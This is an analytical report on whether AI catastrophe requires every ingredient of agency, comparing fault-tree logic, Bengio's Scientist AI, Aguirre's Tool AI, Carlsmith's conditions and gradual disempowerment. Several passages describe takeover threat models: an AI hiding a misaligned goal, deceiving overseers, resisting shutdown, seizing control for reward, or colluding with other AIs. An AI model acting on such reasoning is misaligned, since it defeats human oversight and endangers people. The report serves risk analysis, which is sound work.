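# Does catastrophic AI risk need every ingredient of agency at once?

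## The ingredients of agency and how causes combine

In writing about artificial intelligence, agency is a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world with little human direction. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI trace many of them to agency, above all loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Some of these researchers propose building systems that lack part of what makes an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, bases such a proposal on three pillars of agency. Others reply that people or surrounding software would put the missing part back, or that catastrophe can happen without it. The two sides disagree about which catastrophes become impossible if an AI has no lasting goals or never acts unprompted.

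Answering this report's question requires an account of what agency consists of and a logic for causes that produce an event only in combination. Safety engineers developed such a logic decades ago for missiles and nuclear reactors.

### Goals, planning, persistence and self-initiation

Writers divide agency in different ways, but four ingredients matter most to this debate.

Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others and acting to bring them about. The philosopher Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, borrows a test from Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. A chess engine passes because a player can better predict its moves by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator fails because supposing that it is trying to produce correct sums doesn't help anyone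 predict its output. The test is easy to pass. Bacteria pass it, and so, in Dung's view, do large language models, since it is useful to attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately. Dung reserves a higher grade of goal-directedness for systems that represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and then choose the action with the highest expected value. A proposal for AI "without goals" therefore has to specify which grade it rules out, since even a chess engine has goals in the lower sense.

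Planning means comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted results before acting. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, does this when it simulates how a game might continue before choosing a move. An image classifier, which assigns a label to a picture, does not plan. Some systems fall in between. They learn from reward that a certain move tends to lead to good results later, but they don't simulate the sequence. These systems don't meet the definition above, but Dung credits them with a minimal ability to plan because they have learned to take steps that are valuable only for what they lead to.

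Persistence means carrying goals, memory or state from one call or session to the next. Dung mentions a chatbot that lacks persistence because it cannot transfer what it learns in one dialogue to another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that would need it. A company tells the agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term, so it has to track whom it hired and how they performed.

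Self-initiation means starting to act without a new request from a person. Dung calls this minimal autonomy and contrasts a video-game AI, which keeps acting in its virtual world without prompts, with ChatGPT, which at the time acted only when prompted.

None of the four does damage by itself. Nearly every account of AI catastrophe also requires capability, meaning how well a system does what it attempts, and affordances, meaning the actions open to it, such as using tools, accounts and network access. Dung's nearest equivalent to affordances is "efficacy", the extent to which a system's goal-directed behaviour changes the world without someone else's help. A language model that only outputs text has almost none, because a person must read the text and act on it. A video-game AI has a little, confined to a virtual world, and a robot that works unassisted has a lot. Capability and affordances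 also appear in work that starts from hazards rather than agency. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts the relevant features of AI systems into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains.

Each ingredient comes in degrees. Chan and colleagues define agency itself as a matter of degree, and Dung rates every system on five dimensions, so one system can rank above another in planning but below it in self-initiation. Dung holds that most of the dimensions can vary independently. Goal-directedness is the exception, because the others count towards agency only in a system that has some goal. Dung's borderline case is a robot that selects its movements at random. It moves unprompted and affects its surroundings, but it is not an agent. It could still knock somebody over, so removing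 a system's goals may remove its agency in Dung's sense but leave a hazard.

### The model and what surrounds it

A further complication is that an ingredient of agency can come from the model or from the scaffold around it. The model is the trained network by itself. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it prompts, memory, tools or a schedule. Chan and colleagues define scaffolding as any method that "structures the calls to an AI system" to help it pursue goals, and they list additional prompts, memory systems, external tools and planning mechanisms. Their example is AutoGPT, which gives a language model a high-level goal and then has it repeatedly produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. They did not consider the general-purpose models of 2024 to be agents by themselves, but thought scaffolding could make such a model more agentic.

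The deployed system is the model together with its scaffold, its operators and the environment it acts in. Several parties may contribute to it. Microsoft put OpenAI's models, such as GPT-4, into its own products, and a private user could run GPT-4 in AutoGPT at home. The same model can therefore be part of deployed systems with quite different ingredients. This is a reason to follow Jackson and colleagues, who assess risk for the whole AI system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces, rather than for the model alone. An ingredient's supplier is whatever provides it, whether the model, the scaffold, a person or the environment.

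### Fault trees and the removal rule

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backward to the basic events that could produce it. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it on a missile launch control system. Jackson and colleagues write that its first large-scale application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

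Gates connect the events in a fault tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), gives the example of an electrical line that loses all power only when two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. The handbook's example is a valve stuck closed, which may be due to broken hardware, human error or a test.

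Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, combine the two gates in a tree for the "fish doorbell" of Utrecht. An underwater camera films migrating fish at a canal lock, and either the public, watching online, or the lock operator can raise the alert. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Call the public's failure A, the operator's failure B, the power failure C and the closed lock D. Then

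D = (A and B) or C.

A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to bring about the top event. This tree has five: {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it means it is no longer enough. Only {C} and {A, B} are minimal. In a larger tree, an analyst can find the minimal cut sets by starting at the top and replacing each gate with its inputs, which go in one row for an AND gate and in separate rows for an OR gate. The analyst then deletes any row that contains all the events of a smaller one.

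Now suppose the city pays a crowd to watch the camera day and night, so that A never happens. A and B can then no longer combine to cause D. The formula reduces to D = C, so D can still happen, because a power cut still keeps the lock shut.

| Event removed | What is left of D | Can D still happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | yes |
| B | C | yes |
| C | A and B | yes |
| A and B | C | yes |
| A and C | nothing | no |
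| B and C | nothing | no |

Removing one event prevents the failure if and only if that event is in every minimal cut set, because the events in any set without it can still cause the failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues also describe path sets, which are sets of events whose joint absence guarantees that the failure does not happen. The smallest path sets for the lock are {A, C} and {B, C}, so the city has to secure the electricity and at least one of the two sources of alerts.

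Jahanian analyzes a larger case, an industrial safety function with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets, each a pair of components that disables the function if both fail, and no component belongs to all seven. Making the third sensor perfectly reliable would eliminate three of these pairs. To eliminate all seven, an engineer would have to make at least three components perfectly reliable: that sensor, the relay and one of the valves.

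Applying fault trees to AI takes care because the events in a fault tree either happen or do not, while the ingredients of agency come in degrees. Stamatelatos and colleagues handle the same problem with temperature by setting a threshold, so that an O-ring fails when the temperature is below the critical value at which its material stops being pliable. The matching event for an AI might be "keeps its memory for longer than a month", but nobody has measured a critical length of memory the way an engineer can measure the critical temperature of rubber. A fault tree also describes only one configuration at one time, so a tree for a deployed system goes out of date when an operator adds a tool.

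Standard trees also assume that a further failure never rescues a system that has already failed, which may not hold here. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues covers hazards from incompetence as well as competence. If a system can do damage because it plans badly, removing its ability to plan may prevent one kind of harm but make another possible.

The most serious problem is that the list of routes to catastrophe may be incomplete. Classical methods assume that analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system fails, and Jackson and colleagues judge this a poor fit for language models in open-ended environments unless analysts adapt the methods considerably. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attempt such an adaptation in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They point out that developers fit these models to data instead of designing them part by part,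 and so have no complete blueprint of the internal logic. This makes it harder to use the removal rule to show that an ingredient is indispensable to catastrophe than to refute that claim, because supporting the claim requires confidence that the list of minimal cut sets is complete, while refuting it requires only one set that leaves the ingredient out.

### INUS conditions

Philosophers call a cause such as A in the lock tree an INUS condition. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie therefore calls it an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".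 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the formula (C1 and C2) or D1, which has the same structure as the lock tree.

Mackie also allows for a factor that appears in every minimal sufficient condition and is therefore necessary for the effect. A safety proposal that relies on removing an ingredient of agency needs that ingredient to be necessary for catastrophe, not just a cause of some catastrophes. The short-circuit caused the fire, but with better wiring the house could still have caught fire in another way.

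The answer to a causal question depends heavily on what the person asking takes for granted, a background that Mackie calls the causal field. "What causes influenza?" may be a question about human beings in general, or about why only some people fall ill where the virus is already present. The causal field also varies between arguments about AI. Someone who assumes that operators mean well will find fewer routes to catastrophe than someone who counts the operators among the possible causes.

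### Three questions that belong to different gates

People who argue over whether an AI without some ingredient is safe often run three questions together.

One question is whether a single mechanism, meaning one causal story of how AI leads to catastrophe, needs all the ingredients. Suppose loss of control requires goals, planning, persistence and self-initiation, along with capability and affordances. All six are then inputs to one AND gate, so that mechanism fails if any of them is missing.

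Other mechanisms can reach the same harm if the tree has an OR gate higher up. Misuse is the obvious candidate, since a person who wants to do harm can supply the goal and send the prompt. In EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a risk model is conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions together and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Both are simplifications. The entry's example of a mixed case, where disaster follows from either two conditions together or a third alone, has the same structure as the lock tree.

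An ingredient with more than one possible source has an OR gate beneath it. In the stuck valve example, hardware, human error or a test can each close the valve and stop the flow. Self-initiation might likewise come from the model, or from a timer in the scaffold that calls the model every morning. If each of the four ingredients had two possible sources, loss of control would have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 minimal cut sets instead of one. A developer who removed self-initiation from the model would eliminate eight of them.

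An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if loss of control needs all four ingredients, a model without one of them may not be safe, because a scaffold may supply it or misuse may do the same harm without it. Removing an ingredient may also be worthwhile even if many other mechanisms could cause a catastrophe. Closing one route lowers the risk by an amount that depends on how probable that route was and how probable the remaining ones are.

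## The view that every ingredient is needed

If loss of control requires every ingredient of agency at once, a developer can prevent it by removing whichever ingredient is easiest to remove, without solving the harder problem of giving a powerful AI the right goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain its data and answers questions by estimating probabilities, but does not act to bring anything about.

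### The three pillars

Their account of agency builds on earlier ones by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. It has three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

A person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances, however intelligent they are, because they cannot act on the world.

Bengio and colleagues count a system as goal-directed only if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier that has only learned to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer makes one class count double. By this definition, a language model that has only learned to match human text has no goals, although further training usually gives it some. Under Dung's looser test, the same model has a goal even before that training, which is to predict text.

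Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning. It also covers planning, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a special kind of reasoning.

They require all three because of a story about how people lose control. Training gives an AI a goal that differs from the one its designers meant. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so it also starts trying to preserve itself. People can switch it off, which makes them an obstacle. The AI hides its goal while it is weaker than they are, then makes sure nobody can switch it off once it is strong enough.

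Without goal-directedness, the AI has no reason to keep itself switched on. Without affordances, it can't carry out its plan. Without enough intelligence, it can't deceive its overseers or break through computer security, so people keep control. Bengio and colleagues conclude that eliminating any one of these three pillars would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk".

A missing ingredient protects against catastrophe only while it is missing. For example, people might reach a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that wants to preserve itself but lacks the intelligence and affordances to overpower humanity. They would expect the deal to hold only until the AI became capable of a takeover.

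The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and the paper contains at least two possible ones. Narrow AIs, whose intelligence covers a single domain, could collude. And a system that only makes predictions can still change what it predicts, for example if people read its election forecast before they vote. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published, so the system in effect chooses between outcomes, although it prefers none of them. One remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no influence.

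The Scientist AI proposal claims that removing one ingredient of agency is enough to prevent catastrophic risk, but it restricts two. The AI is supposed to have no goals, and its only actions are to compute answers to questions. The proposal justifies restricting both by the need for redundancy in safety protocols, especially because agency comes in degrees. A second restriction helps most if it still holds when the first fails, so it matters whether the ingredients are independent of each other.

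Bengio and colleagues argue that one ingredient, goal-directedness, depends on another, a persistent state, because a system that has settled on something to value must keep track of what it settled on. Their design therefore carries nothing over between queries, and the same question gets the same answer. If they are right, removing the persistent state also removes goal-directedness, at least in part.

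This seems to me too quick an inference if "persistent state" means memory of earlier calls.

A chess program prefers winning in every game without remembering any earlier game, because the preference is part of the program. A trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, also stay the same from one call to the next, so they could hold a goal even if the scaffold deleted every memory. Bengio and colleagues also foresee that a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the question, so they suggest leaving any mention of the AI out of the queries. Deleting a system's memory removes what it has learned about its circumstances more reliably than it removes its goals.

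### How the claim changed in 2026

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a non-technical overview of the project from LawZero, the organization now building the system. Bengio is a co-author. The overview keeps the same three pillars but makes a weaker claim about them. It replaces the 2025 definition, under which an entity was agentic if it could make choices in all three senses, with one under which an entity is agentic "to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars". It also no longer claims that removing one pillar is enough to mitigate most categories of risk, only that doing so "substantially reduces" the risks.

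An overview for general readers may simply use looser words, so this need not be a retreat. But the later wording fits better with pillars that come in degrees. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pillar has a score between 0 and 1 and that danger is their product:

danger = affordances × goal-directedness × intelligence.

If goal-directedness is 0, the danger is 0 whatever the other scores are. If it is low but not 0, the danger also depends on the other two. A system that scores 1 on goal-directedness and 0.3 on each of the other pillars has a danger of 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If developers cut goal-directedness to 0.1 in a later system, but that system scores 1 on affordances and intelligence, its danger is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, slightly higher than the first system's. Nobody has shown that the risks multiply like this, but under any rule that lets the pillars compensate for one another,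 a system with one weakened pillar can still be more dangerous than an earlier one.

Fornasiere and colleagues defend the claim for two of the pillars, affordances and goal-directedness. They argue that an intelligent, goal-directed system without affordances cannot affect the world, and that an intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for any particular purpose. The second argument rules out a sustained campaign against people who try to stop the system, but it doesn't rule out accidents, as Dung's example of a randomly moving robot shows.

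The 2026 design also applies different safeguards to different parts of the system. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can act only with the estimator's approval, so the design can tolerate misleading or even self-serving arguments from it. LawZero therefore relies on restricted affordances for both components, but on the absence of goals only for the estimator. If the estimator had preferences after all, both safeguards would be weakened, because the generator's restrictions depend on the estimator's judgment.

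### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to a different set of three properties. AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", but Aguirre uses the letters for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks arise where all three are high, because this combination makes human beings as effective as they are and would allow machines to replace them entirely.

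Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that stays outside this intersection and under human control. The least problematic tools have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major effort. Tool AI can still be dangerous, in the way a chainsaw is rather than the way a pet tiger is, so staying outside the intersection still leaves risks to manage.

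Aguirre's proposed risk tiers follow the same pattern. A developer would have to register a system that is strong in two properties before training it, and could deploy it only after independent audits and a documented case that the risk of major harm is low enough. For a system strong in all three, the authorities would have to approve a safety plan before training began. The requirements get stricter with each additional property, so Aguirre treats risk in general as a matter of degree, but the worst risks as requiring all three properties.

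Aguirre also defines what it means to lack each property. A system is "weak" if it performs below human experts at its intended tasks, and "narrow" if it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. It is "passive" if it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. A chatbot that waits for prompts therefore isn't passive if a little extra software would let it carry out long tasks unsupervised. Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, although people were already running it in the AutoGPT scaffold. That classification makes sense only if GPT-4 in AutoGPT was too poor at long tasks to count as autonomous. In that case, the model's passivity was partly a lack of skill, and a better model in the same scaffold might not be passive.

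Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing any one of the properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Possible remedies include training models with limited planning ability and building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do.

### Planning that drives behaviour

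The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a longer list in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* It concerns AIs that "go rogue", which means that they seek or hold on to power in ways that their developers did not intend. In the central case, an AI does this because power would help it achieve something else. Carlsmith derives four conditions on the AI's agency:

1. It can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
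2. Planning of this kind actually drives the behaviour in question.
3. Its later behaviour is coherent enough to complete the plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities.
4. The plans it considers include at least one that involves going rogue.

A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second, because it can produce a plan without acting on one. If someone asks a language model for a business plan, it may write a good one without choosing its words by predicting what they will lead to and comparing that with the alternatives. Carlsmith points out that human behaviour isn't always driven by planning either, even though we can plan. A test that asks a model to write plans therefore measures the first condition but not the second. Because the conditions are separate, developers could try to keep a model's knowledge of how to plan while preventing plans from governing its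 actions.

An AI can fail the fourth condition in two ways. It may never think of a rogue plan that it would have rejected anyway, as most employees never consider embezzlement, or it may overlook a plan that it would have adopted. Carlsmith worries more about relying on the second case, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent system kept making a mistake.

On this account, the AI must have agency and also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task within ten minutes may have no time to benefit from hacking into more computers. Finally, going rogue has to be the AI's best option overall. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company with a 50% chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how content she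 is with her job, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

The conditions for a takeover are not independent, because greater capability can satisfy several of the others. Their number alone therefore doesn't show that a takeover is improbable. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route that its inhibitions allow. It would then only have to prefer the result to its best alternative.

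Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, because useful autonomous workers would meet them. Existing agents meet many of them. But Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful cognitive work from AIs that don't meet the conditions. Such AIs might, for example, plan only over short periods or know too little about their situation to see how they could gain power.

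### Two stories with one shared ingredient

A critic of the conjunctive view might object that there are many stories about AI takeover, and that removing an ingredient from one leaves the others intact. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, offers material for a reply by examining two well-known stories. In Evan Hubinger's, an AI behaves well during training only because doing so serves a hidden long-term goal. In Ajeya Cotra's, training teaches an AI to value reward itself, and after deployment the AI seizes control to secure more of it.

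The stories differ in what the AI wants, but according to the essay both depend on "consequentialist planning". An AI plans this way if its preferences about the state of the world stay the same across contexts and extend beyond the current training episode, and if it chooses actions because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences. Without such preferences, Hubinger's AI would have nothing to gain from pretending. Cotra's AI would have no evident motive to take over after training if it cared only about reward within the current episode.

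Let P be consequentialist planning, X everything else that Hubinger's story requires and Y everything else that Cotra's requires. Then

takeover = (P and X) or (P and Y) = P and (X or Y).

P is in both branches, so removing it blocks both stories, and the number of stories is no objection by itself.

The formula covers only two stories. Carlsmith also mentions an AI that comes to value power for its own sake, which still seems to need P, since having power is itself a state of the world. In a stranger case, an AI with a very short time horizon helps another AI take over because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will soon be rewarded for helping. That AI lacks lasting preferences of its own, so the case shows how a story can do without an ingredient that looked indispensable. Carlsmith regards both cases as less central.

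Removing P is also a smaller change than removing goals in general. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If the rat starts six steps away and walks all six, it makes sense to say that it has a goal. An AI assistant can have goals in this sense without consequentialist planning. In one session it might set reminders so that its user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and in another it might investigate a scientific question. It pursues both goals competently, and the first extends beyond the session, but each comes from the prompt and no single aim connects them. If such systems are possible, developers can remove the ingredient that the two stories share and still have a useful assistant.

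One objection is that a temporary goal could become a lasting one, because an AI is more likely to achieve a goal if it protects that goal from change. The essay accepts that this protection would have some benefit. Carlsmith's example of the employee suggests that the benefit may not be decisive, since she would also benefit from $10 million but has other things to weigh against it.

### Comparing the lists

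The table sets the three lists against the four ingredients of agency, along with capability and affordances.

| Ingredient | Bengio and colleagues | Aguirre | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | a pillar | not listed separately | concern for outcomes over a long enough period |
| Planning | part of intelligence | part of autonomy, as many-step tasks | required, and must drive behaviour |
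| Persistence | needed for goal-directedness | omitted | partly, as coherence in carrying out a plan |
| Self-initiation | omitted | omitted, though autonomy comes close | omitted |
| Capability | intelligence | intelligence and generality | understanding of how to gain power, and a sufficient chance of success |
| Affordances | a pillar | part of autonomy | the rogue options open to the AI |

None of the lists requires an AI to start acting without a request, which is their most striking gap. Aguirre's autonomy concerns what a system does after it starts, so a system that works for a week without supervision is autonomous even if a person set the task. People would also assign the tasks Carlsmith has in mind, such as a week-long coding project or running a company, and an AI could meet all of Carlsmith's conditions while carrying one out.

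The Scientist AI waits for questions, and Bengio and colleagues count this in its favour. But waiting protects people only if each request leads to very little, such as a single probability rather than a week of unsupervised work. A developer who removed only self-initiation would leave all of Carlsmith's conditions in place.

Persistence is an intermediate case. A long plan needs something to keep it on course, but that could be a goal in the weights, notes in a file or a single session that lasts long enough. The lists therefore support only the claim that an AI that takes control for its own ends needs aims that last long enough, planning that drives its behaviour, and sufficient capability and affordances. This is narrower than the claim that all four ingredients are necessary.

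### How far the argument reaches

Even the narrower claim is useful only if developers know when they have removed an ingredient. The lists describe the levels in words, and nobody has measured where the danger begins. Aguirre calls autonomy strong if a system can perform many-step tasks "without significant human oversight". This definition separates a self-driving car from an image classifier but gives no threshold for how many steps are too many. For Carlsmith, the time horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can gain and use power. A limit of one week might therefore be safe for one model but too long for a faster successor.

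Affordances are no easier to eliminate. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it. Someone has to read its answers for it to be useful.

The argument is also limited to dangers from a system's own aims, as its proponents acknowledge. Bengio and colleagues intend the Scientist AI to prevent accidental loss of control, and they call for separate measures against misuse, including by people who would turn it into an agent. Aguirre would probably put an AI with expert knowledge of virology in a higher risk tier even if it were narrow and passive. Such a system would lack two of the three properties, but a person who wanted to start an epidemic could supply the aim and carry out the plan.

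## The view that catastrophe can come without a single AI agent

An AI needs lasting aims to take control for its own ends, but people could also lose their influence or their lives through AI without such aims. Writers who stress this possibility hold a disjunctive view, in which several mechanisms can lead to catastrophe and they need different ingredients of agency.

### From one story to many

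Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, objected that most discussion of AI risk followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI with general intelligence, and the AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. A sceptic can reject this story by doubting any one part, so Sotala listed alternatives for each part.

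The AI might need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, rather than superintelligence. Its owners might release it to make money, or because they are confident that it is safe, so it might not need to escape. It might even be in charge while confined, if it only advised a company but its advice had never been wrong and no employee dared to ignore it. It would not have to wait until it was sure of winning, since a rival AI might move first. Sotala also counts advantages that fall short of world domination but are large enough to threaten a catastrophe, defined as serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths.

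Most of these alternatives are different ways to meet the requirements for capability and affordances. They leave the requirement for goals unchanged, and in two of Sotala's four example scenarios AIs still turn against people to pursue their own plans. In another scenario, "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another because the AIs are good at them, until the AIs make all the decisions. This can happen without any AI having aimed for it.

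### Different mechanisms, different variables

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deny that capability, autonomy, access and persistence form a universal checklist for catastrophe. They give each mechanism its own set of variables:

| Mechanism | Variables |
|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | capability, access, weak safeguards, autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment |
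| Misuse | capability, access, weak safeguards, severity of the misuse |
| Organizational failure | capability, access, weak safeguards, organizational vulnerability |
| Competitive deployment | capability, access, weak safeguards, pressure to deploy |

Autonomy and persistence appear only in the first row. Sienicki and Sienicki also think that anyone who multiplies all the factors, so that a single zero removes the risk, has to justify doing so for the particular mechanism. A system with zero persistence can still cause harm, because a single action can have lasting effects even if the system never runs again.

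Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in every row, so they are better candidates for necessary ingredients of catastrophe. But the table is weak evidence for this, because Sienicki and Sienicki have not calibrated any of the scores, and they warn that a variable left out of a row may still matter there.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly separates mechanisms, describing six risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from people or AI, and whether it involves one agent or many. Sudden loss of control comes from a single AI competent enough to make and carry out plans. Gradual loss of control is unintentional and involves many agents, and the harm may come from people, AI or both. Chin also cites an earlier classification of catastrophic risks that includes agency as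 a dimension, with "no agency" as a possible value.

Two of Chin's six risks hardly depend on what the AI itself does. In one, countries race to develop AI, and rising tension between them leads to war. In the other, data centres use so much electricity from fossil fuels that they worsen climate change, whatever the models running in them can do. The "AI" in "catastrophic AI risk" can therefore refer to an industry or a political contest as well as to a system that acts. These two cases are less useful for judging safety proposals, because nobody claims that an AI without goals would prevent a war over AI. Gradual loss of control is a harder test of those proposals, because the AI's own work contributes to the harm.

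### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another, which they think may matter more, is that none of these systems can work without human labour and thought. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

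People earn money as workers and spend it as consumers. About 60% of US gross domestic product pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have good reason to make what people want. If AI becomes able to do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight would lose business to companies that don't. Households would then earn a smaller share of national income and, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, have less influence over what the economy produces. Growth could hide this change. Kulveit and colleagues present one simplified model in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

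Culture depends on people to hold ideas and pass them on. When an ideology ruined the communities that adopted it, it usually disappeared with them. If AIs write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, an idea can spread because it suits AIs and survive however much it harms people.

States depend on people in at least three ways. Governments that rely on taxes have a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them, and this reason can weaken in countries that rely on oil revenue. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. AI could supply the revenue, staff the security forces, and draft and interpret the laws. Each of these changes would make governments need their citizens' cooperation less.

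Kulveit and colleagues discuss the economy, culture and the state in that order, but they don't claim that the changes must follow it, and they expect the systems to drift at different rates. Some changes do depend on earlier ones. A government can't fund itself from taxes on AI companies until those companies earn a large part of the national income, but it could automate its police long before then.

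Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems may not correct one another. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but they say this would only shift the burden. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against rules that would slow automation.

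No AI has to seek power at any point in this process. Managers automate to keep up with competitors, governments automate to keep up with other governments, and lonely people choose AI companions because the companions are patient and always available. Every AI may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process does not depend on "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs".

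Some writers on AI safety see a precedent in human history. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning it over centuries. Many people each extended their own influence a little, for example by making a better tool or settling the next valley, and that was enough. This shows that a group can gain lasting power even if none of its members aims that far ahead. Carlsmith's condition that an AI must care about outcomes over a period long enough to gain and use power may therefore apply to one AI acting alone but not to a large population of them. The comparison doesn't show that a takeover could happen without goals or plans, because those people had both.

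### What gradual disempowerment needs

The claim that catastrophe requires no agentic action is plausible if it is about AIs' motives, but much less plausible if it is about their abilities. In this account, AIs replace managers, civil servants and soldiers. An AI that runs a supply chain has to plan, track earlier orders and have the authority to place new ones. If AIs could only answer questions, the army would still consist of people, who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

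Aguirre's argument therefore applies here too, because replacing people drives gradual disempowerment. A rule that kept any AI system from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would probably slow the process considerably, even though Kulveit and colleagues describe no AI that rebels.

The process doesn't require an AI with aims beyond its assigned tasks. The AIs don't have to act on their own initiative, since employers can give the instructions. The abilities involved can also be spread across several systems. One AI might choose suppliers, another might write regulations and a third might patrol a border. A developer who made sure that no model had secret long-term goals would not prevent this process.

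In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the trend. People act on their interpretation of what is happening to them. For example, customers who believe that a bank is about to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. A society that expected to lose its influence to AI might likewise respond with mass protest, political conflict or a refusal to use the technology.

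Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. The possibility of resistance makes gradual disempowerment less probable, but it doesn't show that disempowerment needs an AI with goals of its own. It also affects whether the loss would be permanent, as it must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Workers who have lost their economic power can still vote, revolt, or strike in the jobs that humans still do. The strongest reason to expect permanence is the automation of police and armies, because a government with such forces could put down a revolt without human help. As long as people fill those jobs, much of the earlier damage may be reversible.

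### Accident through shared reliance

A second mechanism requires even less of the AI. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term "systemic risks" for dangers that arise from how AI fits into larger systems, and say these risks "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". One of their examples is a failure that cascades through interconnected infrastructure.

The process begins when many organizations adopt the same model, or applications built on it, because it is cheap and works well. If the model has a flaw, they all acquire it. The flaw may stay hidden for years, until an unusual event causes every copy to make the same mistake at about the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki call this common-mode failure and distinguish it from propagation, in which the failure of one service brings down another. Communications need electricity, for example, and deliveries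 of food and medicine need communications. Both kinds of failure can happen together, and the crisis is worst if they also disable the services that would normally organize a response.

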